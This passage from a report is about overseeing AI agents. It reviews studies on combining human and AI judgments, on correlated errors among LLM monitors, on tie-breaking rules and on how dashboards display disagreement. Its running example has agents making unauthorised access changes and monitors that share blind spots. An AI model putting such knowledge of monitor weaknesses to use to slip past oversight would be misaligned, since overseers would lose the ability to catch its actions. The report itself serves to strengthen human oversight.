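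Hesitating over a three-to-two vote may not have reduced participants' accuracy much. If AIs are equally accurate and make independent errors, a three-to-two majority is only as reliable as a single AI, because two votes on each side cancel out. The majority would be right 70% of the time overall, but only about 57% of the time when it contradicted a participant whose own answers were right 64% of the time. Yet in all three tasks, participants switched less often when a three-to-two majority disagreed with them than when a single AI did. Some of that caution may have been sensible, because the profiles on which the AIs split were probably harder.

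Shared errors could also explain why five AIs were no better than three. If the AIs' errors were independent, a majority of three would be right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But these AIs were simple decision trees trained on the same 500 profiles, so the extra two probably improved accuracy by less than that.

Tsuchiya and Baba also gave the AIs faces, names and a conversational style for another 88 participants. These features did not significantly change the participants' accuracy or how much they relied on the panel.

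### When parts of one system agree

In panels like these, unanimous verdicts are usually more accurate than split ones, so it makes sense to follow them more often. Testing whether people respond to the appearance of agreement itself requires cases in which agreement is unrelated to accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) built a set of such cases from German used-car adverts.

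Their 240 participants each judged whether the asking price was reasonable in each of 16 car adverts. The AI model GPT-5.1 had assessed each car three times: from the photographs alone, from the specifications alone, and from both together. All participants saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two component verdicts. Three car experts had decided the correct answers. The researchers chose the adverts so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time, both when the components agreed and when they disagreed.

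The verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the components agreed, so participants' greater acceptance of it when they saw agreement could only come from how they interpreted the display. If the verdict had been right 90% of the time when the components agreed and 60% when they disagreed, participants would have had good reason to accept it more often when they saw agreement.

| | Components hidden | Components shown |
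|---|---|---|
| Components agree: accepted correct verdicts | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Components agree: corrected wrong verdicts | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Components disagree: accepted correct verdicts | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Components disagree: corrected wrong verdicts | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Showing participants that the components agreed made them accept the verdict more often, whether it was right or wrong. Showing disagreement changed almost nothing. Accuracy still rose by 3.8 points when the components agreed, because most verdicts were right. In every 100 of these cases, participants accepted about seven more correct verdicts and three more wrong ones.

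That does more harm than good if accepting a wrong verdict is more than about 2.2 times as bad as rejecting a correct one. For the engineer, missing an unauthorised change is ten times as bad as pausing unnecessarily. A display that made the engineer accept both correct and mistaken all-clears more often could therefore do more harm than good, even if it raised the share of correct decisions.

The participants had some reason to treat agreement as informative, because nobody had told them it was uninformative and in most systems it does carry some information. The experiment could not show whether people would learn to use disagreement if it predicted errors. The figures for corrected errors rest on only eight wrongly assessed adverts of each kind, so they are less certain than the figures for accepted verdicts.

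Half the participants also saw written explanations, which raised acceptance of correct verdicts from 69.9% to 74.6% without significantly changing how often participants corrected wrong ones. But each component's explanation covered only its own evidence, and the researchers kept any mention of conflict out of the combined explanation, so participants never learned why the photographs and the specifications pointed to different answers. Mishra and colleagues cite Reingold and colleagues as evidence that explaining each model's view can increase overreliance, although that experiment mainly found a decrease in overreliance.

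### Do these studies conflict?

Lu and colleagues found that disagreement reduced reliance on the AI and agreement did not increase it, while Mishra and colleagues found almost the reverse. Differences in how much people initially trusted the AI may explain this. Lu and colleagues' typical participant accepted 87% of correct verdicts without a second opinion, which left little room for agreement to raise the figure. In Mishra and colleagues' car study, acceptance started at about 70%.

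The two studies also displayed disagreement differently. In the film study, a contradictory second opinion left participants with one opinion on each side. In the car study, when the photographs and specifications disagreed, the combined verdict sided with one of them, so participants saw two verdicts against one. Participants in the car study may have assumed that the system had already resolved the conflict. An engineer might likewise ignore a disagreement between parts of one monitor but take one between two separate monitors seriously.

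Tsuchiya and Baba's results fit the car study better than they first seem to, because agreement had a larger effect than disagreement in both. In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, a unanimous panel of three AIs raised switching by 20 to 30 points compared with a single AI, while a two-to-one split lowered it by only 5 to 10. This comparison is rough because different people saw the single AI and the panel, and the unanimous cases were probably easier.

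Participants may have failed to learn what disagreement meant because they got little or no feedback. Mishra and colleagues gave none, and Tsuchiya and Baba revealed the correct answers for only three practice cases. Feedback would probably help, but it was not enough in Zonca and colleagues' experiment, where people judged moving dots.

All four studies used verdicts with only two options, so their results are hard to apply to monitors that report probabilities. People usually compromise between estimates such as 5% and 60%, which they cannot do with two opposite verdicts. Turning probabilities into verdicts can also create a disagreement or hide one. At a 10% threshold, 5% and 60% become "let it run" and "pause", although both are above the 2% base rate. Estimates of 12% and 95% both become "pause", although they would call for very different follow-up.

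### Why agreement between similar monitors is weak evidence

The two component verdicts in the car study came from the same model, so any gap in its knowledge of car prices could have affected both. Monitors built on one model have the same weakness. Sasahara and colleagues point out that people can't tell from unanimity alone whether a panel is right.

In the earlier example, three assessors each misjudge 10% of unauthorised changes and 10% of authorised ones. If all three are monitors and 2,000 out of 100,000 changes are unauthorised, each monitor clears 200 of those by mistake. If the monitors' errors are independent, only two unauthorised changes get past all three.

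Now suppose the monitors run on one model that cannot recognise a certain way of gaining access, and that this accounts for 160 of each monitor's 200 misses. All three then clear the same 160 changes. If they share the same proportion of their false alarms, their agreement is worth very little:

| Verdicts the engineer sees | Chance the change is unauthorised after all-clears | Chance after alarms |
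|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 0.23% | 16% |
| Three monitors, independent errors | 0.003% | 94% |
| Three monitors, mostly shared errors | 0.19% | 18% |

When monitors mostly make the same errors, three all-clears are barely more reassuring than one. If an unauthorised change could cause $500,000 of damage and a pause costs $500, pausing is worthwhile when the risk exceeds 0.1%. Three all-clears from independent monitors would put the risk well below that threshold, but if the monitors were similar, it would still be nearly twice the threshold.

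People tend to miss this difference. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Yousif, Aboody and Keil in which people treated agreement between dependent sources as independent confirmation, even after learning that only independent support should count. Repeated answers from one system can have a similar effect. In a small exploratory study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants said they became more confident when ChatGPT gave the same answer several times.

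Using monitors from different companies helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models on multiple-choice questions. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong option on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors, so replacing weak monitors with better ones could make their remaining mistakes overlap more.

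Such overlap limits what a majority vote can achieve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, so when the majority was wrong, a dissenter was usually right, but the vote didn't show which one.

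*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four models got six of them wrong. According to the study, agreement between models from different companies is not in itself evidence that they are right. That seems too strong, because shared errors usually reduce the value of agreement without removing it. The sample was also small, and the models' tendency to choose the same wrong option could be due to chance.

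These tests measure how often models are wrong on the same cases and how often they give the same wrong answer, and an overseer should keep the two measures separate. Two models can both get a multiple-choice question wrong but give different answers, which at least warns the user. A monitor that reports only "authorised" or "unauthorised" has just one way to be wrong about a given change, so two monitors that fail on the same change always agree. The measure that matters for such monitors is how often they fail on the same cases.

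A company could measure this by planting 100 unauthorised changes in a test environment. If each of three monitors misses ten and their errors are independent, all three would miss the same change in only about one in ten such tests. If all three miss the same eight changes, their agreement deserves little more weight than a single monitor's verdict. People who did not build the monitors should design some of the planted changes, because a test written by the same model could easily leave out the kinds of change that model cannot recognise.

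## Should the overseer or a formula do the combining?

Simple rules usually combine human and AI judgments more accurately than people do in their heads. They work best when the AI hasn't influenced the human judgment, so people still have to assess the risk themselves. An overseer should overrule the result mainly when they know something the rule leaves out, for example that a monitor has broken.

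A company could organise the work in four ways. The engineer could read the log and every risk estimate together, then reach a judgment. The engineer could instead record an estimate before seeing the others, then revise it. The engineer and the monitor could also judge the case separately, with a rule combining their answers. Finally, the company could use a rule to decide which cases a person sees.

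### A second person breaks the tie

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule that needs no arithmetic. A person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without the AI's advice, and that person's answer is final.

Suppose each person is right with probability $p_H$, the AI is right with probability $p_{AI}$, and their errors are independent. The rule is then right with probability

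$$p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})\,p_H + (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,p_H$$

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person picks the correct answer. If people are right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, the sum is 0.72 + 0.064 + 0.144, or 92.8%. That is more accurate than either alone, and 26% of cases need a second person.

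The rule amounts to a majority vote among two people and an AI, except that the company consults the second person only when their vote could change the result. The rule can therefore do worse than the AI alone. If people are right only 70% of the time, the rule is right 86.8% of the time, and the company would do better to follow the AI.

Berger and colleagues simulated the rule using ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments. They paired people who had judged the same case unaided and calculated the decision the rule would have produced. They then compared the rule's accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice.

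| Task | When people saw the AI's advice | Gain from the rule, in points (95% interval) | Cases needing a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | with the case | 6.7 (3.0 to 10.3) | 49% |
| Predicting rearrest | after their own answer | 5.8 (4.6 to 7.1) | 38% |
| Skin cancer, 20 dermatologists | after their own answer | 4.7 (−3.3 to 12.1) | 35% |
| Deepfake videos | after their own answer | 4.6 (1.1 to 7.8) | 42% |
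| Skin cancer, 109 dermatologists | after their own answer | 3.3 (1.0 to 5.7) | 33% |
| False headlines | with the case | 3.0 (−4.2 to 9.9) | 48% |
| Colonoscopy, experts | at least two weeks after their own answer | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.5) | 20% |
| Tone of book reviews | with the case | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) | 22% |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | at least two weeks after their own answer | 1.1 (−0.1 to 2.5) | 25% |
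| Tone of beer reviews | with the case | 0.3 (−1.7 to 2.3) | 30% |

Across all ten, the rule was about 4.5 points more accurate than advised people, although four of the intervals include zero. Judging first did not clearly keep people from being less accurate than the rule, but the tasks differ too much to compare the two ways of giving advice fairly.

The rule did better because people rarely change their minds. In 21% of cases, the AI disagreed with a person and was right. People who saw its advice switched to the correct answer 34% of the time, while an independent second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time. In another 13% of cases, the AI disagreed and was wrong. Advised people did better in these cases, keeping their correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time. Per 100 cases, the rule therefore gained about eight correct answers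 and lost about four.

The rule was 10.4 points more accurate than advised people when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, so the rule is more accurate overall if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. In these datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time.

Some of the gain may come from extra labour, since the rule used between 1.2 and 1.5 people per case and each advised person worked alone. A fairer test would give each advised person a colleague too. In practice, tie-breakers would know that the case was disputed, which could make them more careful or tempt them to guess which side the AI was on.

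The largest gain also came from a task where the rule was a poor choice. People could barely tell fake hotel reviews from real ones (51% correct), while the AI was right 87% of the time. The rule's accuracy on this task, calculated from the formula, is about 69%, far below the AI's.

A company that adopts the rule should have its best people break the ties. In the five datasets where the same people judged with and without advice, the rule was 6 to 17 points more accurate than giving people AI advice when the tie-breaker was strong, depending on the first person's skill, but 1 to 3 points less accurate when the tie-breaker was weak.

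All these figures weight every error equally, which an overseer of rare harms can't do. Suppose 2% of access changes are unauthorised, and the monitor and two reviewers each correctly classify 90% of both kinds of change, with independent errors. If the monitor and the first reviewer disagree, their evidence cancels out and the risk is back at 2%. The second reviewer's answer then raises it to 16% or lowers it to 0.2%. If the threshold for pausing the agent is 10%, the engineer can follow the second reviewer. But if an unauthorised change could cause $500,000 of damage, the threshold is 0.1%, and the engineer should pause the agent as soon as the first two disagree, because the second reviewer's answer could only lower the risk to 0.2%.

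### Does a prior view help or hurt?

People seem to combine others' estimates better when they have no view of their own. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked 67 students about the calories in 20 foods. Half were told the food's name, wrote down an estimate, saw five from other people and then gave a final answer. The other half saw a letter in place of the food's name, along with six other people's estimates.

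The students who didn't know what the food was gave more accurate final answers, with an average error of 66 calories, compared with 76 for those who knew. Advice reduced the error of the students who knew the food from 91 to 76, but they kept their first estimate 52.5% of the time. They had six estimates to draw on, including their own, and were about as accurate as the average of any two. The plain average of all six had an error of 55, lower than that of either group.

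Confidence showed the opposite pattern. Students who knew the food gave themselves a 56% chance of being close to the truth, while those who didn't gave themselves 47%. An overseer's confidence in their own combined estimate is therefore a poor reason to prefer it to a formula's.

In a second study with 89 people, nobody had to write down a first estimate, and the errors were almost the same (76.0 and 66.1). People apparently form a view as soon as they know the question, even if nobody asks for it. Asking the engineer to record an estimate before seeing the monitor's therefore probably doesn't make the later combining any worse, and it gives the company an independent figure that a formula can use.

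In a third study, with 92 people, one group combined the estimates before learning the food's name and could then revise their answers. Their average error was 63.9 before they learned the name and 66.2 afterwards, both well below the 78.2 of people who had known it from the start. Learning the name raised their confidence from 44% to 60% without making them more accurate.

An overseer could copy this by combining the risk estimates before opening the log. This does not mean overseers should never read the log.

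The students lost little by not knowing the food, because one more calorie guess adds little to five others. But a log may contain the one fact that settles the case. Averaging was close to the best method for calories, but it gives too low a figure when two risk estimates are both above the base rate and rest on separate evidence.

Someone who has no estimate to defend could also do the combining. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel mention a panel of physicians that drew up guidelines for gallbladder surgery. Its administrator could not express an opinion and only combined the members' views with an averaging formula.

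### When unequal weights beat the average

A plain average ignores differences in accuracy, but people who try to allow for those differences will misjudge them. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, worked out mathematically when the attempt is still worthwhile. They assumed two unbiased estimates with independent errors. If the variance of a person's own errors is $\sigma_J^2$ and that of the adviser's is $\sigma_A^2$, the best weight on the advice is

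$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_J^2}{\sigma_J^2 + \sigma_A^2}$$

If the person's variance is three times the adviser's, the optimal weight on the advice, $w^*$, is 75%. The expected squared error grows with the square of the distance from $w^*$, so an imperfect weight beats the simple average whenever it is closer to $w^*$ than 50% is. In this example, any weight between 50% and 100% beats the average. If the adviser is only slightly better and $w^*$ is 55%, the weight must fall between 50% and 60%, which few people could manage by intuition.

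When one estimate is much more accurate than the other, people can therefore misjudge the weights by a lot and still beat a simple average, provided they give the more accurate estimate more weight. They often fail to do this when the better estimate is an adviser's, because people tend to favour their own. Anyone who gives a better adviser less than half the weight always does worse than the average. The students who guessed historical dates gave advice a weight of 0.27 when the best weight was 0.44. Equal weights of 0.5 would have been closer, so by this test they should have averaged.

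The model covers one person and one adviser. With ten monitors, an overseer would have to judge how accurate each one is, and Bednarik and Schultze note that the errors in such weights add up to the point where equal weights are usually more accurate. The model also doesn't account for shared errors.

### Radiologists with an AI's probabilities

The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues compared 227 radiologists with a statistical combination of the same information. The radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history. On an accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of cases, the AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined the AI's probability with a radiologist's unaided estimate scored 0.88.

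On average, the radiologists achieved none of this gain when they saw the AI's probabilities. Their estimates moved towards the AI's, and improved when the AI was confident that a disease was absent but got worse when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how the radiologists updated:

$$\ln(\text{final odds}) = b \times \text{AI's evidence} + d \times \ln(\text{own odds})$$

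The AI's evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which its reading should multiply the odds of disease. Someone who follows Bayes' rule has $b = d = 1$ and counts only what the AI adds to their own reading. The radiologists had $b = 0.26$ and $d = 0.88$. If the AI's reading should have multiplied the odds by ten, the radiologists multiplied them by only about 1.8.

They also treated the AI's reading as separate evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had looked at. This double counting can move people in the wrong direction, whereas underweighting alone would only have made the AI less useful. Suppose the engineer has read a log carefully and puts the risk at 1%, and the monitor reports 5% from the same log. With a base rate of 2%, an engineer who treats the report as separate evidence will go up to 2.5%. If the monitor's estimate reflects only what the engineer had already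 considered, the engineer should stay at 1%.

Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, suggested two remedies in an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025). Companies could train people to reason about probabilities, or build AI systems that focus on information people aren't already using. The second seems more promising for monitors, which could check approval records while the reviewer reads the log.

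### Sending people only the uncertain cases

Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment supports a different division of labour. In its first stage, 1,501 online participants were shown a calibrated probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they judged whether statements were true. The researchers used the results to predict how accurate several procedures would be.

| Procedure | Predicted accuracy |
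|---|---|
| People alone | 67.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| People see the AI's probability on every statement | 73.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest alone | 74.8% |
| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest with its probability | 75.1% |

"Confident" here means a probability below about a third or above about two-thirds. A second experiment tested all of these procedures except the AI alone, and the results were within 1.6 points of the predictions.

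People helped most when the AI was most uncertain. When its probability was 50%, they were right 62% of the time. They overruled the AI too often when it was confident, so removing those cases from their review raised accuracy. Showing them the AI's probability on the remaining cases made almost no difference. The best procedure in the table did about as well as a formula that statistically combined human and AI probabilities, so the company would gain little from building such a formula.

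The radiology experiment suggests the same conclusion. Its best arrangement gave most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help.

For the engineer, the uncertain cases are those near the action threshold rather than near 50%. If the threshold is 10%, a reviewer's opinion could easily change the decision when the monitor reports 8% or 15%, but seldom when it reports 0.01% or 95%. The fact-checkers' cutoffs would be badly wrong here, because they would let the agent run without review at any figure below a third.

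When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with the better GPT-5.6 Sol in their calculations, the best procedure gave people a much smaller, though still substantial, share of the statements. That procedure was barely more accurate than the AI alone, so the case for human involvement would then have to rest on something other than average accuracy.

### What the overseer may know

One such reason is private information. In the radiology experiment, clinical history, which the AI did not have, brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the verdict of a panel of specialists. An engineer's private information can matter much more. If the folder's owner says on the phone that they approved the change, the engineer should let the agent go ahead, whatever risk the formula gives.

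A formula's base rate can also go out of date. Suppose the company reorganised its folders yesterday, and agents are now making hundreds of legitimate access changes. A formula that uses last month's base rate of 2% will overstate the risk until someone corrects it, which the engineer who sat in on the planning meeting can do at once.

A faulty monitor is the most serious case, and some procedures handle it worse than others. Suppose a software error makes the monitor confidently clear every change, and each reviewer independently recognises 80% of unauthorised changes. A reviewer working alone still catches 80%. Under the tie-breaking rule, both reviewers have to flag a change to override the monitor, so the company catches 64%. If the company sends reviewers only the changes the monitor is uncertain about, it catches none, because no change reaches a reviewer. A company that sorts changes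 this way should also send reviewers a random sample of those the monitor rates with confidence.

Accountability is harder to weigh. Berger and colleagues point out that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can bear legal and ethical responsibility. Their rule preserves some of this responsibility because at least one person supports every final decision. When the AI alone decides the cases it is confident about, responsibility falls on whoever chose the cutoffs. That may be acceptable for pausing an agent, which people can reverse in minutes, but less acceptable for cutting off a customer.

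None of this justifies overruling a formula on a general feeling that its answer is too high or too low. An overseer who does that is back to combining the estimates in their head. A company could allow overrides but ask the overseer for the specific fact the formula lacked, then check later whether the overrides were better than the formula's answers. These experiments did not test such a policy, so it would be worth trying on a small scale first.

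### What a formula needs

Fitted weights and cutoffs require past cases with known outcomes. The fact-checking researchers calibrated GPT-4o on about 42,000 statements that people had labelled true or false. A company that oversees agents will have far fewer confirmed incidents. If the monitor had reported 60% on ten past changes and six were unauthorised, the true rate for such reports could plausibly be from about 26% to 88%.

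Outcomes can be hard to establish even in medicine. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the radiology experiment used the average opinion of five specialists as its standard. A company could do the same with a panel of senior engineers, but a formula fitted to their opinions would reproduce any mistake they share.

The monitor also has to stay the same long enough for the company to check its calibration. A new model behind the monitor can change what a report of 5% means, and a new agent can change the base rate. After either change, the company has to check the calibration again, perhaps before it has collected enough outcomes from the previous version.

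Apparently no one has published a count of how many companies that oversee AI agents meet these conditions, but probably few do for serious incidents. Even OpenAI found no real example of the worst incidents to fit weights to in five months of monitoring its coding agents.

Tie-breaking and equal weights require no fitting, so they are the better starting point while outcome data is scarce. The company still needs a rough estimate of how accurate its reviewers and monitors are, because tie-breaking helps only if the reviewers are good enough. Planted test cases can provide this estimate sooner than real incidents, as long as the reviewers don't know which cases are tests.

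## How should an oversight dashboard show disagreement among monitors?

An oversight dashboard should show every separate estimate next to a combined one, on the same screen and from the start. Experiments with forecast charts support this, though most participants were members of the public who looked at charts about disease, weather or climate. The evidence for showing other details, such as the base rate or whether two monitors share a model, is more indirect.

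### Five displays and their errors

Each way of showing a disagreement protects the overseer from some mistakes and makes others more likely.

| Display | With estimates of 5% and 60% | Guards against | Invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled number | 32.5% | Discarding the estimate furthest from one's own | Mistaking a conflict for agreement |
| Range | 5–60% | Counting similar monitors several times | Leaning to the worst end, or assuming the middle is likeliest |
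| Every estimate as a point | 5%, 60% | Never learning of a lone warning | Picking a winner, or counting copies as separate evidence |
| Vote count | 1 of 2 above the threshold | Losing track of many estimates | Following a unanimous panel when it is wrong |
| Detail only when monitors conflict | Details open | Overload on routine cases | Trusting agreement between monitors that share errors |

A pooled number usually helps because the overseer doesn't have to combine the estimates, but 32.5% looks the same whether the assessors reported 5% and 60% or both reported 32.5%. Separate points show the difference, but readers must then combine the estimates themselves, and Padilla and colleagues found in 2026 that some just pick one forecast. A vote count also hides how far each estimate is from the threshold, and people are more willing to accept a wrong verdict when they see several AIs agree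 on it.

A company that wants its dashboard to show details only when monitors conflict has to define a conflict. It could show them whenever estimates fall on both sides of the action threshold, but with a 10% threshold, this rule would miss a pair such as 12% and 95%. The rule would also hide the details when two copies of one model agree, which is when the engineer most needs to know that they are copies.

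### Trust is a poor guide

People tend to trust a display more when it leaves out disagreement. *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments with 1,299 US residents, using charts of forecast COVID-19 deaths. In the first, 200 people each saw 16 charts in random order. One chart showed a single pooled forecast, 14 showed two to 15 separate forecasts, and one showed a 95% interval, a band meant to contain the outcome 95% of the time. Participants rated each chart's trustworthiness from 0 to 100 and predicted whether deaths would rise, fall or stay the same over the next two weeks.

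People trusted the interval most. Trust was about 10 points lower for the pooled forecast and lowest for two separate forecasts, about 36 points below the interval. Trust generally rose as the charts showed more forecasts, then levelled off at six to nine.

The two most trusted charts, the interval and the pooled forecast, led to some of the worst predictions. Deaths fell by 32% over the next two weeks, but participants leaned less towards a fall when they saw either of these than when they saw most of the other charts. This is limited evidence because participants had only one outcome to predict, and any chart that made them more optimistic would have looked accurate in those two weeks.

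The second experiment, with 299 people, used forecasts for the same fortnight. Of the 99 people who saw charts without an added best or worst case, 49 were unsure which way deaths would go when the chart showed two forecasts, compared with five when it showed the interval and six when it showed the single forecast. An engineer who sees only a monitor's 5% and a reviewer's 60% is in a similar position to the people who saw two forecasts. Being unsure may be the right reaction to two conflicting sources, so a company shouldn't choose a display because it makes reviewers feel surer.

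In the third experiment, 800 people saw the same band labeled as a 25%, 50%, 95% or 99% interval. Their average trust was 51, 53, 70 and 67, respectively. A 25% interval should miss the outcome three times out of four, yet people trusted it about as much as one that should miss half the time. Printing the percentage on the chart as well as in the caption made no difference. An engineer who sees "5–60%" may therefore pay little attention to a note explaining what the range means.

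### A range or separate estimates?

*More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems* (Sarma, Hedayati and Kay, 2025) compared showing forecasts as separate curves with showing them as a band that marks only the two outer edges. Participants decided whether to send blankets to alpacas in Peru on nights that might freeze. Blankets cost $1,000 and a freezing night without them cost $5,000, so sending them was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. In the first experiment, 156 people saw seven evenly spread forecasts, either as curves or as a band.

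The display made almost no difference. In both groups, people acted as if the risk were about three-quarters of the way from the most reassuring forecast to the most alarming one. They favored the higher estimate much more than people in the mall survey, who gave the higher study a weight of 0.54. The task may explain part of the gap, since Sarma and colleagues inferred the weights from decisions, which also reflect caution.

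Participants also set their threshold for acting too high. They sent blankets only when the risk reached about 31%, although the costs justified sending them at 20%. One participant, who claimed to always make the safest choice, sent them only at about 40% or higher. Participants knew the costs but had to work out the threshold themselves, so a dashboard that shows it might prevent some of these errors.

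The second experiment is closer to a panel in which one monitor disagrees with the rest. It showed 142 people 20 forecasts, 19 close together and one far away. About 39% of participants seemed to ignore the distant forecast when it was alarming, compared with about 79% when it was reassuring, so people took a lone warning more seriously than a lone all-clear. The 39% figure may be too high, because a plain average of all 20 forecasts is almost the same as an average that leaves out the distant one.

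An overseer can reasonably give little weight to a lone warning if the other 19 forecasts rest on separate evidence, but doing so is dangerous if those forecasts come from copies of one monitor. Showing the range of forecasts avoids this problem because the lowest and highest values stay the same however many copies report similar figures.

However, a range also hides where the estimates lie within it. In *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared intervals with charts of nine or 22 separate climate forecasts in a study of 480 people. Those who saw intervals were more likely to think that the forecasts clustered around the middle in a bell shape, even when the forecasts did not. If three monitors report 4%, 7% and 60%, a bar from 4% to 60% could suggest that about 32% is the most likely value, although no monitor reported a value close to that.

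Zou and colleagues tested with another 900 people whether a chart can give some forecasts more visual weight. People still recognised the overall pattern when lines were thicker or darker, but very faint lines made them perceive a narrower range. The shading showed how many other forecasts were nearby, not how accurate each source had been. Still, a dashboard that fades forecasts from a monitor with a poor record could make its occasional correct warning easier to overlook.

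### Show the summary and the estimates together

A company could put a summary on the first screen and the separate estimates behind a click. Yang, Wong-Parodi and Fischhoff (2025), in *Visual displays for communicating multiple uncertain forecasts*, tested what people would do if they saw only one of the two. They asked 309 people whether some friends, who would accept up to 300 new COVID-19 cases per 100,000 people, should send their child back to school. One group saw real case forecasts from ten research teams, another saw a summary based on the forecasts' medians, and a third saw both.

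Two of the ten forecasts were unusually high. Of the people who saw only the separate forecasts, 37.5% advised sending a child to school, compared with 49.0% of those who saw only the summary and 55.4% of those who saw both. The first two groups then saw the other display. Their estimates of case numbers became similar, but their advice hardly changed, and the group that started with the separate forecasts stayed the most cautious. The display an overseer sees first may therefore influence their decision even after they have seen both.

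In a second study, Yang and colleagues asked 316 people a question about flu vaccination and varied the order of the ten forecasts they saw. Sorting the forecasts by uncertainty made people's own estimates higher and less certain. These differences disappeared when the page also showed the summary. Yang and colleagues recommend showing both the individual forecasts and the summary by default. Their studies show that people can reach different decisions if they see only half the information, but do not establish which advice was right.

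In *Effects of Forecast Order, Cost, and Risk on Decision Making*, Matzen, Stites and colleagues asked 192 online participants to decide whether to shut off a power line before high winds could start a fire. Each trial began with one wind forecast, and participants could click to add up to 19 more, one at a time. The payments made a shutdown worthwhile when the chance of dangerous wind was above roughly a third.

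When extra forecasts were free, participants looked at about five or six, and at more when the right decision was unclear. It made no difference whether they saw the highest, the lowest or a middling forecast first. When each extra forecast cost one cent, many participants decided after seeing only the first one. If that was the lowest forecast, they shut off the power less often. A few participants in this group who hardly ever paid for more left the power on in 69% of trials where the wind became dangerous, compared with 34% for the rest of the group.

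One cent was a small price when a correct decision earned ten cents and a missed danger cost 25. Matzen and colleagues doubt that real grid operators would be so reluctant to pay. But every extra page also takes time, which matters to an engineer with a long queue of alerts. People in Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment looked at an AI's advice less often when they had to type a longer code to see it. The main estimates should therefore be visible without a click.

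A screen that shows every estimate from dozens of monitors may be too crowded to read. *Striking a Balance* reports two experiments, with 695 and 389 people, that compared ways of showing 24 to 44 forecasts of deaths from a disease. The design that worked best on average sorted the forecasts into eight clusters by predicted value and showed one from each. A lone outlier formed its own cluster, so it stayed on the chart. With this design, people's predictions were closer to the outcome than when they saw every forecast, by about 16% in the first experiment and 11% in the second.

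The second result was only just statistically significant, and no design was best on every measure. The gain may also depend on the data, because most forecasts closely matched the outcome in only one of the five sets. This may have favoured a design that makes the majority less prominent.

A dashboard should group monitors by origin instead of copying the method's grouping by value. Grouping by value would merge two unrelated monitors that report 4% and 7%, which hides the agreement between separate sources. It would also separate two copies of one model if they reported 4% and 30%. No experiment described here tested grouping by origin.

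### Studies of people who oversee AI

There is reason to be cautious about any new oversight screen. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people who checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. When participants saw the usual long list of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that had large effects. A new interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate.

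*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and performance among 36 people who oversaw agents' work on software. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found defects much more often on some than on others.

Overseers may also misunderstand their job. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most people who had to oversee an AI that graded students' tests began by grading all the tests themselves. An engineer who rereads the whole log after every disagreement would be doing much the same, and would have little time left for checks that the monitors can't do.

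Longer studies of real oversight work are rare. Faas, Langer and Baum (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months, and discussed which parts of this work an interface can and cannot improve. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings. None of these five studies appears to vary how a screen presents disagreement among monitors, though other studies may have.

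### One screen, two layouts

Suppose an agent has changed an access setting. Monitors A, B and C report risks of 4%, 7% and 60%, and A and B run on the same model. A human reviewer says 20%. As before, the base rate is 2% and the engineer should pause the agent if the risk is above 10%. The track records below are invented. A poor dashboard might show this:

> Access change: MEDIUM RISK (23%)
>
> 3 of 4 assessors say this change was probably authorised.
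>
> [View details] [Dismiss] [Pause agent]

The 23% is the plain average of the four estimates. An engineer who remembers that the threshold for pausing is 10% would pause the agent, but one who doesn't could easily take "3 of 4" as permission to let it run. That count uses a cutoff of 50%, which is irrelevant to the decision. Only two of the four estimates fall below 10%, and both come from the same model. The dashboard also gives engineers no way to report a case they can't make sense of.

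A better screen would put the decision and its context first:

> An agent changed access to a folder and is still running. Pause it if the risk is above 10%. Of the last 1,000 access changes, 20 (2%) were unauthorised.

| Assessor | Estimate | Unauthorised among past cases with similar estimates | Evidence examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors A and B (same model) | 4% and 7% | 20 of 400 (5%) | Agent's log |
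| Monitor C | 60% | 15 of 30 (50%) | Approval records |
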